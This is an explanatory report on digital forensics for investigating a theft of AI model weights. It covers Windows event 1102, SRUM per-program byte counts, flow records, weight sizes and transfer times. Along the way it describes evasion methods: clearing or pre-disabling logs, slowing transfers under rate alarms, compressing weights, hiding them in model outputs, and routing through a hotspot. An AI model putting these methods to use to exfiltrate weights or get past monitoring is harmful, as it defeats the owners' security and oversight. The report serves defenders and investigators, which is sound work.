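# Forensic artifacts that survive deliberate log tampering

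## What do intruders erase, and why does some evidence survive?

Digital forensics reconstructs past events from the data that computers and networks still hold. Roussev (2019), in *Forensics Knowledge Area*, describes it as working back from a machine's current observable state to the sequence of events that produced it. An artifact is any data a system leaves behind in normal operation that an investigator can use as evidence. Some artifacts are created as records, but many exist for other purposes, such as starting programs faster or calculating a bill.

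Intruders know about at least some of this, and their attempts to spoil the evidence are called anti-forensics. Schneider, Ramming and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 123 papers on the subject. One of the earliest definitions they found, by Peron and Legary in 2005, divides the methods into destroying evidence, hiding it, manipulating it and preventing its creation. Sixty-two of the 123 papers concern data storage, compared with four on network forensics and three on the cloud. These counts reflect what researchers chose to study, not what intruders do, but they suggest that published knowledge of tampering is mostly about disks.

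The theft of an AI model's weights is a hard test for forensic methods. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model. Copying them leaves the original in place, so the owner has no missing file to notice. If an intruder exfiltrates the weights (transfers them out of the organisation without authorisation) and then cleans the logs on the host (the computer they broke into), the investigator has to find some other record of the transfer.

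### Event logs and event 1102

An event log is the record of logins, errors and other events that an operating system keeps on purpose. The three standard Windows logs are System, Application and Security. The Security log matters most after a break-in because it records successful and failed logins, grants of special privileges and installations of new services. Even an intact Security log would not establish whether someone stole model weights. Portland State University's course notes, *Windows Forensic Investigations*, list the fourteen event types that investigators consult most, and none of them records how many bytes were sent.

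An intruder with administrator rights can empty a log with a single command. MITRE's *Indicator Removal* (2020), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, names more than thirty groups, campaigns and malicious programs that clear or delete Windows event logs, among them the Russian group APT28 and the NotPetya malware. Clearing a whole log is also easier than editing it. *Evaluating tamper resistance of digital forensic artifacts during event reconstruction* (Vanini, Hargreaves and Breitinger, 2024) points out that the viewer built into Windows can read and clear event logs but cannot change an entry, so an intruder who wants to remove a single line needs another tool. Some intruders do take more care. MITRE records that the group APT32 cleared selected entries, and that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, cleared logs selectively.

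Every time someone clears the Security log, Windows writes a new entry in it, event 1102, according to Microsoft's *1102(S): The audit log was cleared*. The entry gives the date and time, a logon ID (a number for the particular login session), and the name, domain and security identifier (a unique value that Windows never reassigns) of the account that cleared the log. The System log has a counterpart, event 104.

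The logon ID can be used to find out when the session began only if someone has a second copy of the login record. Microsoft suggests matching the ID against event 4624, which records a successful login, but that event is also stored in the Security log, so clearing the log normally destroys it.

Event 1102 does not prove malice. It records an account, which an intruder may have stolen, but not a motive. Microsoft's *Event ID 1102*, written for Windows Server 2008 R2, calls the event "a normal condition" that requires no action, while Microsoft's fuller page says that administrators should not typically see it and should investigate why it occurred. The fuller page's advice is better for a machine that holds anything valuable, because routine maintenance seldom requires clearing the Security log by hand.

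Event 1102 can also fail to appear. According to Portland State University's notes, clearing the log always produces the event unless someone has tampered with the logging service itself, and MITRE describes attackers who stop that service and delete the stored file. A missing event 1102 is therefore only weak evidence that nobody cleared the log, although the event is good evidence of clearing when it does appear.

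### Why some evidence survives

Set notation makes it easier to see how much a cleared log leaves untouched. Neale, Kennedy and Nuseibeh (2026), in *Reasoning about artefact tampering*, write *A* for the set of all artifacts available to the investigator. An action *X*, such as copying a file, changes that set to *A′*, and the artifacts it adds are

δX = A′ − A.

The destruction of evidence about an action *X* is complete if it removes every member of δX, the set of evidence that *X* leaves, and incomplete if any member remains. The destruction is itself an action, *T*, and may leave its own set of evidence, δT. It is invisible if δT is empty and visible otherwise. An investigator can recognise tampering from any remaining members of δX or from members of δT, so tampering leaves nothing to find only if it is both complete and invisible.

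Now let *X* be the copying of model weights to a machine outside the organisation. The set δX may include a login entry in the Security log, a trace of the copying program in a cache, a tally of network traffic and a summary of the connection on a network device. Clearing the Security log removes the login entry but adds event 1102. Neale and colleagues would call this visible, incomplete destruction, which is about the worst result for an intruder. They suspect that complete and invisible destruction is very difficult on desktop systems such as Windows and macOS, because these write artifacts in so many places and run so many processes that observe the rest of the system. They did not measure this, and they expect intruders to have a better chance on simpler devices.

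Members of δX outlast the cleaning for three reasons, and each has its own weakness.

Some evidence survives because the intruder overlooked a by-product of the system's normal operation. Roussev distinguishes explicit traces, which record an event directly, from implicit traces, which let an investigator who knows how the system works deduce the event. He adds that most traces come from engineering decisions that had nothing to do with forensics. Windows, for example, records the resources each program used in a database called SRUM (System Resource Usage Monitor), and clearing the event logs does not affect it. Such records are protected only while intruders don't know about them. A software update may also change a record's format or stop producing it, and Vanini and colleagues warn that what investigators learned on one version of an operating system may be wrong on the next.

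Deleted data can also survive. Deleting a file ordinarily marks its space as free for reuse, and the old contents stay on the disk until new data overwrites them. Roussev notes that if a unique fragment of a known file is found in space that no current file occupies, the most likely explanation is that the whole file was once there. However, a busy server soon reuses the space, and many solid-state drives erase freed blocks on their own. Sometimes an older copy of the log itself survives in a shadow copy, a snapshot that Windows keeps of a disk volume at an earlier moment.

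Other evidence survives because it is kept off the host, on a different machine or by a different organisation, so an intruder who controls the host cannot use that control to edit it. Portland State University's notes rank sources of evidence by how quickly they vanish. The contents of memory, which are lost at power-off, are near the top, and remote logs, which the notes call "independent of suspect system", are near the bottom. Administrators can create off-host records deliberately by forwarding copies of event logs to a central server. MITRE recommends doing this with as little delay as possible, because an intruder can still erase whatever the host has not yet sent. Forwarding protects only the records sent before the break-in, since from then on the intruder can stop the host from sending anything or feed the server false entries.

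### Five questions about a theft

For a suspected theft of weights, an investigator wants to know five things:

1. Was a tool that could do the copying present on the host?
2. Did it run?
3. How many bytes left?
4. Where did they go?
5. What did they contain?

Most artifacts provide evidence on one or two of these questions. The first two are easy to confuse when reading Shimcache, a store that Windows keeps in order to run older programs correctly. An entry shows that a program file was on the machine. According to Portland State University's notes, it does not prove that anybody ran the program, since Windows may add an entry when a user merely lists the contents of a folder. SRUM is more useful for the second and third questions because it holds the number of bytes that each program sent and received, but the notes list no destination address among its contents. A flow record, which is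 a network device's summary of one conversation, includes the addresses and the byte count but not the content or the program that sent the data.

The fifth question, what data left, is the hardest to answer. Few systems keep a record of transferred content, because it would be nearly as large as the content itself. Investigators usually have to use the size and timing of the transfer, and the files the host could access, to infer what was taken.

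A full answer therefore needs several records that agree. Vanini and colleagues draw on the C-Scale, a scale of evidential strength on which a conclusion ranks higher when independent sources support it, and higher still when those sources are hard to tamper with. Two databases on one host may come from separate parts of Windows, but an intruder with administrator rights can alter both, so they may not be fully independent.

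### Who can alter a record

Vanini and colleagues assess a source on seven factors: its visibility to users, the permissions they need to change it, whether the machine has suitable editing software, any signs that somebody opened the source, encryption, file format, and how regularly the data is organised. They score each factor from 1 (low concern about tampering) to 3 (high concern). They do not add the scores, because a 3 for visibility is not equivalent to a 3 for permissions.

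The permissions score depends on the user's rights as well as on the record. Windows event logs score 3 on a home computer whose owner is also its administrator, but 1 on a company machine whose user has no such rights. Vanini and colleagues add that if an investigator finds signs that an intruder raised their own privileges, files that had seemed out of reach should count as accessible. For an intruder with full administrator rights, that includes practically everything on the host. Their worked examples leave out external sources such as network server logs.

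Carrying the permissions factor beyond the host gives a scale of four levels:

| Whose access an intruder needs | Examples | Position of an intruder who controls the host |
|---|---|---|
| A user | Browser history, lists of recently opened files | Can alter the record at will |
| A host administrator | Event logs, SRUM, Shimcache | Can alter the record, but has to know that it exists |
| A network administrator | Flow records, event logs forwarded to a central server | Needs a further break-in or stolen credentials |
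| An outside provider | A cloud company's billing records | Needs access to the provider's own systems |

The scale measures how hard a record is to falsify, not how much it reveals. A bill, for example, may be almost impossible for a thief to alter but too coarse to show the theft. The differences between levels also disappear when one password gives access to several of them. If the intruder took over an account that administers both the host and the network devices, flow records are no safer than event logs. The investigator therefore has to establish which accounts the intruder held before relying on either.

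### What a missing record means

If the investigator finds no record of the transfer, somebody may have erased the record, the system may have discarded it to make room for new entries, or the system may never have made one. Roussev cautions that a lasting digital trace is "neither inevitable" nor a natural consequence of computing, so the last explanation is often right.

Erasure supports the strongest conclusion because it means somebody with sufficient access removed the record. Unless this was innocent maintenance, the obvious motive is concealment. According to Portland State University's notes, event 1102 with no security events before it strongly indicates deliberate destruction. The contents of the erased entries remain unknown.

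If log entries are missing because they expired, their absence supports no conclusion about the theft. MITRE gives the default size of the Windows Security log as 20,480 KB, or roughly 23,000 events. A server that logs 1,000 events an hour would fill it in about 23 hours, after which each new entry normally replaces an old one. Other stores delete data by age. SRUM keeps data on programs for about 30 days and network data for 60 days, according to Portland State University's notes. A log that has run out of room is full, and its oldest entry is about as old as its capacity would predict, whereas a cleared log is short and begins abruptly.

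When a record never existed, the reason is usually a setting. Windows logs event 4688 each time a program starts only if an administrator has enabled the policy for it, so the lack of a 4688 entry for a copying program means nothing on a machine where that policy was off. Intruders can exploit the same settings. Neale and colleagues distinguish destroying an artifact, which has to happen after the action it would reveal, from eliminating its source, which has to happen before. Disabling a log in advance eliminates the source, as does a technique MITRE describes, in which the attacker sets the log to reject new entries once it is full. The machine then has fewer records than it should, but to notice this an investigator needs to know what is normal, perhaps from a similar machine that nobody attacked.

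How much an empty search should lower suspicion depends on how likely the record was to be created, to last until the investigation and to escape the intruder. In an invented example, a theft has a 90% chance of creating a certain record on the host, the record has a 50% chance of lasting until the investigation, and the intruder has a 50% chance of missing it. The theft then leaves something to find in 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 22.5% of cases. An investigator who thought theft and no theft equally likely, and who finds nothing, should lower the probability of theft from 50% to about 44%. If the record is instead stored off the host, where the intruder can't reach it, and has a 90% chance of being created and a 90% chance of lasting, the theft leaves something to find in 81% of cases. Finding nothing should then lower the probability of theft from 50% to about 16%.

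## How much data is a copy of model weights, and which machines would it pass through?

How likely a theft is to leave a record depends partly on how much data it moves. For model weights, that amount is easy to estimate. If a model has *N* parameters (the individual numbers that training adjusts) and its files use *b* bytes for each, the size of a copy in bytes is

S = N × b.

Developers commonly store each model parameter as a 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit number, which takes 2 bytes, 1 byte or half a byte. A model with a trillion parameters therefore takes up about 2 TB, 1 TB or 0.5 TB. The examples from here on use the 8-bit, 1 TB model.

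The Chinese company Moonshot AI released a public model of this scale, Kimi K2, in July 2025. It has 1 trillion parameters. Its weights come as 8-bit numbers, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, a deployment guide for vLLM, a program that runs such models. The formula therefore predicts 1,000 GB. Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, put the published files at 958.52 GB, about 4% less.

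The format matters as much as the number of parameters. Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, but *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives its size as only 1.56 TB. The model's documentation, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 4-bit weights, for which the formula predicts 1.4 TB. The other 0.16 TB is probably scaling factors and parts of the model that Moonshot AI kept at higher precision. A developer may also hold the same model in several formats. A thief would probably prefer the smallest one that works well, so an investigator should find out which formats existed before deciding what size of transfer to look for.

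### How long the transfer takes

Sending *S* bytes at *r* bits per second takes 8*S*/*r* seconds. The one-terabyte example is 8 trillion bits. At 10 Gbit/s, which a single data-centre server can reach, the transfer takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. At 100 Mbit/s it takes about 22 hours. An intruder who wanted to avoid a visible spike could spread the copy over 30 days at a steady 3.1 Mbit/s, or 33 GB a day. These are minimum times, since other traffic, slow disks or a slow destination would lengthen them.

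Slowing the transfer lowers its rate without changing the total. Sending 1 TB over a month takes 3.1 Mbit/s, less than many high-definition video streams use, so an alarm that reacts to speed might miss it. A record that adds up bytes by program or destination would still reach 1 TB by the end of the month.

Early evidence can also expire during a slow copy. On the busy server described earlier, the Security log would overwrite the intruder's first login within about a day, with 29 days of copying still to go. SRUM keeps 60 days of network data, which would cover the whole transfer if the investigator arrived within a month of its end.

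### How far a thief could compress the weights

A thief can send less data by compressing the weights first. Developers already compress models to make them cheaper to run, but their versions have to work immediately, while a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with further training. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tests how much smaller a copy can be when it can be repaired later, and claims compression of 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs". A 2024 workshop version, *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* (Brown and Mazeika), claimed up to 16 times.

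Both ratios start from 16-bit weights, so sixteen-fold compression leaves about 1 bit per parameter, or about 125 GB for a trillion-parameter model. The one-terabyte example already uses only 8 bits per parameter, so compressing it to 1 bit makes it eight times smaller. Dividing it by 16 would give 62.5 GB, which would require half a bit per parameter.

The main evidence for the 16-fold figure comes from Qwen2-1.5B, a small public model with 1.5 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues compressed it to 1.15 bits per parameter, which is strictly a 14-fold reduction, and then trained it on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to repair it. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which guessing earns about 25%, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. The damage was clearer in its log loss, the model's average error in predicting ordinary web text, which rose from 3.28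 to 3.69. When the model was compressed further, to 0.58 bits per parameter, its MMLU score was 48.4%.

A larger model, Qwen2-7B, did much worse. Its score fell from 70.5% to 61.2% at 2.26 bits and to 48.5% at 1.52 bits. But it received only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth as much as the smaller model, so the two results do not show whether larger models are harder to compress.

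Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models are easier to compress. They compressed the weights of Llama-3-70B to 0.1 bits per parameter, a ratio of 160, and the result stayed close to the originals. Claims of 100-fold compression and beyond are based on this result, but Brown and colleagues lacked the resources to test whether the compressed model still worked. For a trillion-parameter model, 144 GB (1.15 bits per parameter) is therefore a better-supported estimate than 12.5 GB (0.1 bits), although it is extrapolated from a model several hundred times smaller. An investigator should look for copies of either size.

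| Copy of a trillion-parameter model | At 10 Gbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s | Spread over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB (8 bits per parameter) | 13 minutes | 22 hours | 33 GB a day |
| 144 GB (1.15 bits) | 2 minutes | 3.2 hours | 4.8 GB a day |
| 12.5 GB (0.1 bits, quality untested) | 10 seconds | 17 minutes | 0.4 GB a day |

Brown and colleagues also say that compression could cut the time for a theft from months to days. That estimate assumes that the thief has to hide the weights inside the model's answers to as many as 200,000 fake accounts, rather than upload them openly. Their calculation uses a model with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each and lets the thief use up to a tenth of the data in each answer. If each account receives ten pages of text and one image a day, their formula gives 118 days without compression and 3.7 days with 32-fold compression. With text alone, it gives about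 6,000 days without compression and 188 days with it.

They also assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day, however active the thief is, though they acknowledge that more activity might raise it. On that assumption, shortening the text-and-image theft from 118 days to 3.7 reduces the total chance of detection from about 11% to less than 0.5%. But 32-fold compression leaves half a bit per parameter, slightly less than the 0.58 bits at which Qwen2-1.5B lost 8 points on MMLU. The 3.7-day estimate therefore applies to a more damaged copy than the one said to have minimal trade-offs.

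Compression makes the outgoing transfer easier to overlook, since 4.8 GB a day could look like ordinary work. But it also adds activity on the server, because the program still has to read the full set of weights from disk or memory and then do a lot of computation. Brown and colleagues note that a defender could notice this computation, although a thief might process the weights in small pieces to keep the load down. Their estimates of success don't account for the chance that the computation is noticed.

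### Where developers keep weights

AI developers publish only outlines of where they keep their weights, but these are enough to sketch the likely path of a copy. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes research systems built on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI keeps the weights in cloud storage accounts and connects these to its own environment through private links to reduce their exposure to the internet. Employees need approval from more than one person to access that storage, and the permission expires after a set period. Outgoing traffic can reach only destinations on an approved list. OpenAI withholds the details of its detection systems.

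OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation for risky workloads, designed so that breaking into one would not by itself give an intruder access to the internet or other internal networks. OpenAI also said it was improving how it collects and monitors security logs, so an investigator can't assume that the current logging was in place at the time of an older theft.

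Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit the rate at which data can leave the environments that hold its weights. Because the weights are so large, such a limit makes them slow to steal. If the limit were 100 Mbit/s, for example, a thief would need at least 22 hours to send the one-terabyte example, and the unusual bandwidth use could trigger an alarm in the meantime. Compression to 144 GB would cut that to about three hours. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and said it expected to lower them until stealing the weights before detection became very difficult.

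More than one organisation may also hold the weights. Anthropic's longer report on these protections covers models running in the environments of outside partners, who have to keep audit logs and apply equivalent security controls. A 2024 report on securing model weights by the research organisation RAND lists 38 ways to steal them, including finding an additional, less secure copy. An investigator who checks only the main storage system could miss a theft from another copy.

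Encryption could change which machine the thief needs to reach. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on an OpenAI proposal to keep weights encrypted until they reach the GPU (the kind of chip that usually runs large models) and to let only authorised GPUs decrypt them. Files taken from storage would then be useless without the keys, so the thief would have to obtain the keys or attack a system that handles the decrypted weights.

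### The path of a copy

A likely path for the copy runs from the storage system to a Linux server with GPUs or similar accelerators. The copy might then pass through a staff workstation or a cloud account before it reaches the egress gateway, the controlled point where traffic leaves the organisation's network. Each stage can produce different records.

| Stage | What the thief does there | Records it could leave |
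|---|---|---|
| Storage system | Reads the weight files | Access logs, measurements of data read |
| Linux server with accelerators | Gathers the weights and perhaps compresses them | Login records, command history, file timestamps, measurements of load |
| Staff workstation | Relays the copy, or only sends commands | On Windows, SRUM's byte counts and traces of programs |
| Cloud account | Stores the copy temporarily | The provider's activity logs and bills |
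| Egress gateway | Sends the copy out | Flow records, logs of blocked connections |
| Outside machine or service | Receives the copy | The hosting company's records, which an investigator may need a court order to obtain |

A real theft might skip several stages. An intruder on the Linux server could send the weights straight to the gateway. An intruder with a stolen cloud credential might copy them from one storage account to another inside the same provider, and the data would never cross the developer's gateway. Someone who carried a disk out would leave no network record of the transfer.

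A low byte count on a workstation does not rule out its involvement in a theft, because the commands and the data may take different routes. Anthropic's list of ways it could be attacked begins with employees' laptops and phones, which an intruder might use only to reach a more powerful machine. A laptop could control the theft with a few megabytes of commands while a server sent the terabyte of weights. Traces of the programs that ran on the laptop may therefore be more informative than its byte count.

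If the intruder removed traces only from the Linux server, the investigator can still compare records from the storage system and the gateway. For an uncompressed 1 TB copy, both should show a transfer of roughly 1 TB. Similar totals at similar times would be good evidence that the records describe the same transfer. A mismatch does not rule out theft, because with compression 1 TB might leave storage and only 144 GB cross the gateway.

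### Ordinary traffic around the weights

Large reads of model weights are routine inside an AI developer's network. To answer users' requests, a server must load the weights into its accelerators' memory, and a large model needs several servers at once. According to vLLM, running the 8-bit version of Kimi K2 with a long context takes at least 16 GPUs of a common type, which usually means two servers. Each running copy of the model needs its own full set of weights. If a developer started 50 copies in a week, and each read the one-terabyte example from storage, the legitimate reads would total 50 TB, and one more read by a thief would add 2%.

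Training causes large reads too. A training program regularly saves its progress in a checkpoint, a set of files that includes the current weights. OpenAI writes in an account of its supercomputer network that a single network failure used to often crash training jobs, forcing them to restart from a saved checkpoint. Such failures can happen at any hour, so a large read at three in the morning is not suspicious on its own. More useful signs are an unfamiliar account, a machine that does not normally run the model, or a full read with no model starting afterwards.

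A developer may send a lot of data outside its network, but it goes to many people in small amounts. Brown and colleagues assume that a text-only service has 100 million daily users and sends each of them about 30 KB a day, or 3 TB in total. A stolen terabyte could be hidden in that company-wide total but would stand out in a breakdown by destination. Even if the thief spread the copy over 30 days, one destination would receive 33 GB a day, about a million times as much as a typical user.

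Brown and colleagues add that servers that answer users' requests have a narrow, predictable job, which makes unusual traffic easier to recognise. The contrast with normal traffic is less clear for research machines, which do more varied work, and for services that send out images or video.

Some large outward transfers are legitimate, such as delivering weights to a partner's data centre, publishing an open model or sending a backup to another company. These transfers are rarer than internal loading, and somebody normally plans them in advance, so the investigator can compare each one with the developer's approvals and list of expected destinations. A terabyte sent to an unfamiliar address with no matching approval needs an explanation, even if the logs on the sending machine are empty.

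## Does Windows record how much each program sent over the network?

Since Windows 8, desktop versions of Windows have counted the bytes each program sends and receives and stored the totals in the System Resource Usage Monitor (SRUM) database. Some of this data appears in the App history tab of Task Manager. Investigators paid it little attention until 2015, when Yogesh Khatri of Champlain College published *Forensic implications of System Resource Usage Monitor (SRUM) data in Windows 8*. In *Digging into the System Resource Usage Monitor (SRUM)*, Cohen credits that paper with the first description of the database.

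In a theft of model weights, SRUM would matter most on a staff workstation, because the servers that run large models usually use Linux. If a thief relayed the weights through a Windows workstation, SRUM could show which program sent them and which account ran it, neither of which is in a flow record.

### How a transfer becomes a row in the database

SRUM is part of the Diagnostic Policy Service, a Windows background service, and is on by default, according to Digital Investigator's *Evidence of Execution*. It keeps a running total for each program and writes the totals about once an hour to a database file, C:\Windows\System32\sru\SRUDB.dat. Each row therefore covers only the time since the previous write. On a machine that Cohen examined, the file took up 28 MB.

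Recent versions of Windows 10 and 11 have at least nine data tables in this file, several of them about batteries and energy use. The tables that bear on a transfer are these:

| Table | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Network Data Usage | Bytes sent and received by each program |
| Network Connectivity Usage | When the machine joined a network, and for how long |
| Application Resource Usage | Every program that ran, with its processor time and the bytes it read from and wrote to disk |
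| App Timeline | When a program's activity ended and how long it lasted |
| SruDbIdMapTable | The names behind the numbers that the other tables use for programs and accounts |

Suppose that an intruder on a workstation runs rclone, a legitimate command-line program for copying files to cloud storage. The intruder uses it to pass the one-terabyte example from the company's storage to an outside account at 100 Mbit/s. A full hour of this would add a row like the following to Network Data Usage (the values are invented):

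| Column | Value | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| TimeStamp | 12 September 2026, 03:23:00 UTC | The moment when Windows wrote the row |
| AppId | 412 | C:\Users\Public\rclone.exe |
| UserId | 57 | The security identifier of the account that ran the program |
| InterfaceLuid | A number that includes the type code 6 | An Ethernet adapter |
| BytesSent | 45,000,000,000 | 45 GB sent |
| BytesRecvd | 45,000,000,000 | 45 GB received |

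The row contains only the numbers. To find the program, the investigator looks up 412 in the IdIndex column of SruDbIdMapTable and reads the program's full path from the IdBlob column beside it. Looking up the account number in the same way gives a security identifier. The row's L2ProfileId column identifies the network the machine was using. The investigator can find a wireless network's name in the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings.

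The 22-hour copy would appear in 23 or 24 rows whose BytesSent values add up to 1 TB. The equal number of bytes received suggests that the workstation was passing data along rather than sending files of its own. At 10 Gbit/s, the transfer would fit into one or two rows. If the thief spread it over 30 days and the workstation stayed on day and night, each hourly row would grow by only 1.4 GB. That could pass for a video call or a backup, so the investigator should look at rclone's total instead.

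Several free tools do the lookups and add up the traffic. Mark Baggett's SRUM-DUMP turns the database into a spreadsheet. Packt's *SRUM*, part of a book on incident response, recommends another, SrumECmd. For a company with thousands of machines, Velociraptor's *Windows.Forensics.SRUM* can collect the database from each one and total the traffic by program, user and network adapter. Keeping the adapters separate makes sense because a VPN may cause the same data to be counted twice, once for rclone on the VPN's virtual adapter and again for the VPN program on the Ethernet adapter.

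Descriptions of these tools are not always reliable. In *SRUM-DUMP Version 3*, a walkthrough of his own tool, Baggett (2025) writes that the network tab doesn't list the suspect program directly, so the investigator has to match times with another tab. The AppId column makes this matching unnecessary. An earlier SANS Internet Storm Center post about the same tool describes a network tab that identifies NC.EXE, a simple program for sending data, as the sender of a large transfer.

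The database may also need repair before any tool can read it. Digital Investigator notes that responders often find it in an inconsistent state because the machine did not shut down cleanly. Windows includes a repair program, esentutl, but investigators should run it on a copy and on the same version of Windows to avoid damaging the evidence.

### What the row proves

The example row is strong evidence that a program at that path ran and sent about 45 GB. Microsoft's *Guidance for Incident Responders* describes SRUM as one of the few reputable sources of evidence of execution. The row remains even if someone deletes the program.

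The network table is weaker evidence of which program ran. An intruder could rename rclone.exe to look like part of Windows, and the table doesn't store a hash (a fingerprint computed from a file's contents) that would expose the change. The folder the program ran from may still look suspicious. Magnet Forensics' *SRUM* shows the WannaCry ransomware running from C:\ProgramData\qchpkpkovx300, where no ordinary program would be.

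The account needs similar caution because the intruder may have stolen its password. But its security identifier stays in the database even if the intruder created the account for the theft and deleted it afterwards, so the investigator can look for other programs that ran under the same identifier.

The row doesn't include file names or anything else that describes the content, so 45 GB of weights looks the same as 45 GB of video. A browser's total is even harder to interpret because it combines an upload with everything else the browser sent in that hour.

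The absence of rows can also be evidence, if SRUM was working at the time. Digital Investigator describes a seized workstation that remained switched on. A defence expert claimed that investigators had logged in as the suspect and planted files. The examiners used SRUM to show that nobody had logged in and started programs after the seizure.

### How accurate the byte counts are

Two bloggers tested SRUM's counts by uploading files of known size. ogmini (2025) used the Edge browser to send a 944 MB disc image to a file-sharing site. SRUM recorded 1,003,993,221 bytes sent by Edge, about 1.4% more than the file's size. ogmini also checked the figure by opening the database in a second tool. In *An Overview of SRUM Forensics*, 0xvighnesh (2022) describes a smaller test in which SRUM recorded 716,000 bytes for a 655 KB file. That is 7% or 9% too many, depending on whether a kilobyte is 1,024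 or 1,000 bytes.

Digital Investigator attributes such differences to protocol overhead (the addressing and control data sent with the content), resent data, and compression. A browser also sends its own requests, which make up a larger share of the total when the file is small. If the 1.4% excess held at any size, SRUM would show the one-terabyte example as about 1.014 TB. However, neither blogger tested anything close to a terabyte, and two uploads are little evidence for a figure that might decide a court case.

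The 1.4% is lower than it would be if SRUM counted the header of every packet. A full-sized packet on most networks carries up to 1,460 bytes of content and at least 40 bytes of headers, so the headers alone would add 2.7%. SRUM may therefore leave some headers out. Investigators should not treat a difference of a few percent between SRUM's total and a flow record of the same transfer as a sign of tampering.

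Counting can also stop altogether. Windows has a Network Data Usage driver that examines packets as they pass, and its name suggests that it supplies the figures in SRUM's network table. Intel warns that its Killer network software can leave this driver stopped, because the two conflict when they examine packets at the same time. Ctrl.blog's *Fixing the Windows 10 Data usage report when it stops counting data* describes a related fault and traces it to older security and networking products. The report in the Settings app still listed software that the blogger had uninstalled at least a week earlier but omitted an app he wanted to check.

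Neither source mentions SRUM, so the effect on its database is an inference, but it is easy to check for. If the browser appears in Application Resource Usage every day but has no recent rows in Network Data Usage, the network count has probably failed. In that case, a missing row for rclone is not evidence that rclone sent nothing.

### How closely SRUM dates a transfer

The timestamp on each row of the network table shows when Windows wrote the row. In ogmini's test, the upload began at 2:14 p.m., but its row was dated 2:23. All programs recorded in the same write share a timestamp, even if one finished 50 minutes before another started. Microsoft therefore warns that SRUM's timestamps give only a general timeframe.

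To narrow down the time, an investigator also has to check the previous write. If Windows wrote rows at 02:23 and 03:23, the traffic recorded in the 03:23 rows took place between those times. If one of those rows shows 1 TB sent, the transfer averaged at least 2.2 Gbit/s, which would rule out a slower connection.

Writes are usually 50 to 70 minutes apart. According to Digital Investigator, a much shorter or longer gap often means the machine shut down, slept or hibernated. If the machine slept overnight, the next row may therefore describe a few minutes of activity before and after the sleep.

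The App Timeline table, which Microsoft added in Windows 10 version 1803, may offer better precision. Cohen uses its end time and its duration in milliseconds to work out when a program ran, and reports that the table sometimes includes valid network totals. Digital Investigator says the newer tables need more research. An exact time from this table is therefore a lead to check against other records, such as the start and end times in a flow record.

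### Whether SRUM records the destination

The published structure of SRUM's network tables has no column for IP addresses. Afonin (2025), in *Analyzing the Windows SRUM Database*, an article for the forensic software company Elcomsoft, states that SRUM records outgoing IP addresses and port numbers, but does not identify a table or column that holds the addresses. If SRUM did record them, a single database on the workstation could show how much data left, which program sent it and where it went.

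The source code of Plaso, an open-source tool for building timelines from digital evidence, shows which fields it reads from each table. For Network Data Usage, these are a row number, a timestamp, the program, the account, the network adapter, two values about the network profile, and the bytes sent and received. For Network Connectivity Usage, the time and length of the connection replace the byte counts. Neither list includes an address or a port. Binalyze's *SRUM*, which documents a commercial collection tool, lists matching fields for the network data.

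SRUM could still store destination addresses elsewhere in its database. Plaso supports only some of the tables, and OpenText's *srum database parser* lists one called SDP Network Provider without explaining its contents. Until someone produces a row that contains an address, investigators should assume that SRUM does not record the destination and look for it in flow records.

SRUM records which network the workstation had joined, and this could reveal a transfer that flow records miss. A thief might avoid the egress gateway by connecting the workstation to a phone's wireless hotspot. None of the traffic would then pass through the company's network devices, but SRUM would still count the bytes and link them to the hotspot's profile, and the registry would hold the hotspot's name and the time of the first connection.

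### How long the rows last

Estimates of how long SRUM keeps data range from 30 days to more than 60. Afonin and Baggett both give 30. Digital Investigator gives about 30 as the norm but commonly finds up to 60, while Cohen often sees more than 60. Portland State University gives 30 days for programs and 60 for network data, which would explain much of the disagreement. The 60-day figure also fits a Microsoft programming interface for network usage, which accepts a start date up to 60 days back, although Microsoft's description does not mention SRUM. Afonin says administrators can change the retention period.

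Because the period is uncertain, a low total may not mean a small theft. Suppose that a thief sent the one terabyte in the example at a steady rate over 30 days, and the investigator copied the database ten days after the transfer ended. The rows would add up to 1 TB if the database held 60 days of data, but only about 667 GB if it held 30, because the first ten days of the transfer would be missing.

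In Digital Investigator's tests, when a computer had been off for weeks, Windows typically deleted data older than 30 days from SRUDB.dat as soon as it restarted. The investigator should therefore copy the disk before starting the machine. Shadow copies may contain older versions of the database. Deleting the usage history in Task Manager does not immediately remove the rows from SRUDB.dat.

The most recent activity may also be missing. Magnet Forensics says Windows writes the data every hour and at shutdown. Digital Investigator found that the shutdown write has been unreliable since Windows 10 version 2004 (released in 2020), including in Windows 11. In tests with shutdowns less than ten minutes apart, the records reached the disk only after the machine had restarted and stayed on through the next hourly write.

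A 13-minute transfer could therefore be missing from a disk that an investigator removed shortly afterwards. If the computer is still running, the investigator could avoid this by waiting up to an hour for the next write, but an intruder who still had access would then have more time to destroy evidence.

The version of Windows determines whether the unwritten data exists anywhere else. Cohen, Magnet Forensics and Fischer's *Beyond Windows Forensics with Built in Microsoft Tooling* all describe temporary storage in the registry. According to Digital Investigator, Windows 8 stored the data this way, but Windows 10 and 11 no longer do. Magnet Forensics applies its description to every version since Windows 8, perhaps because the early research dealt with that version. On a current machine, an investigator should not count on finding the last hour of data in the registry. The registry file is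 still worth copying, because without it the investigator may not be able to name the wireless networks.

### Why Windows Server is different

Windows Server has included SRUM since the 2019 edition, but Microsoft's incident response team warns that per-program transfer data "is only available on Desktop operating systems". This is a serious limitation, because a server is more likely than a laptop to have both a copy of the weights and a fast connection.

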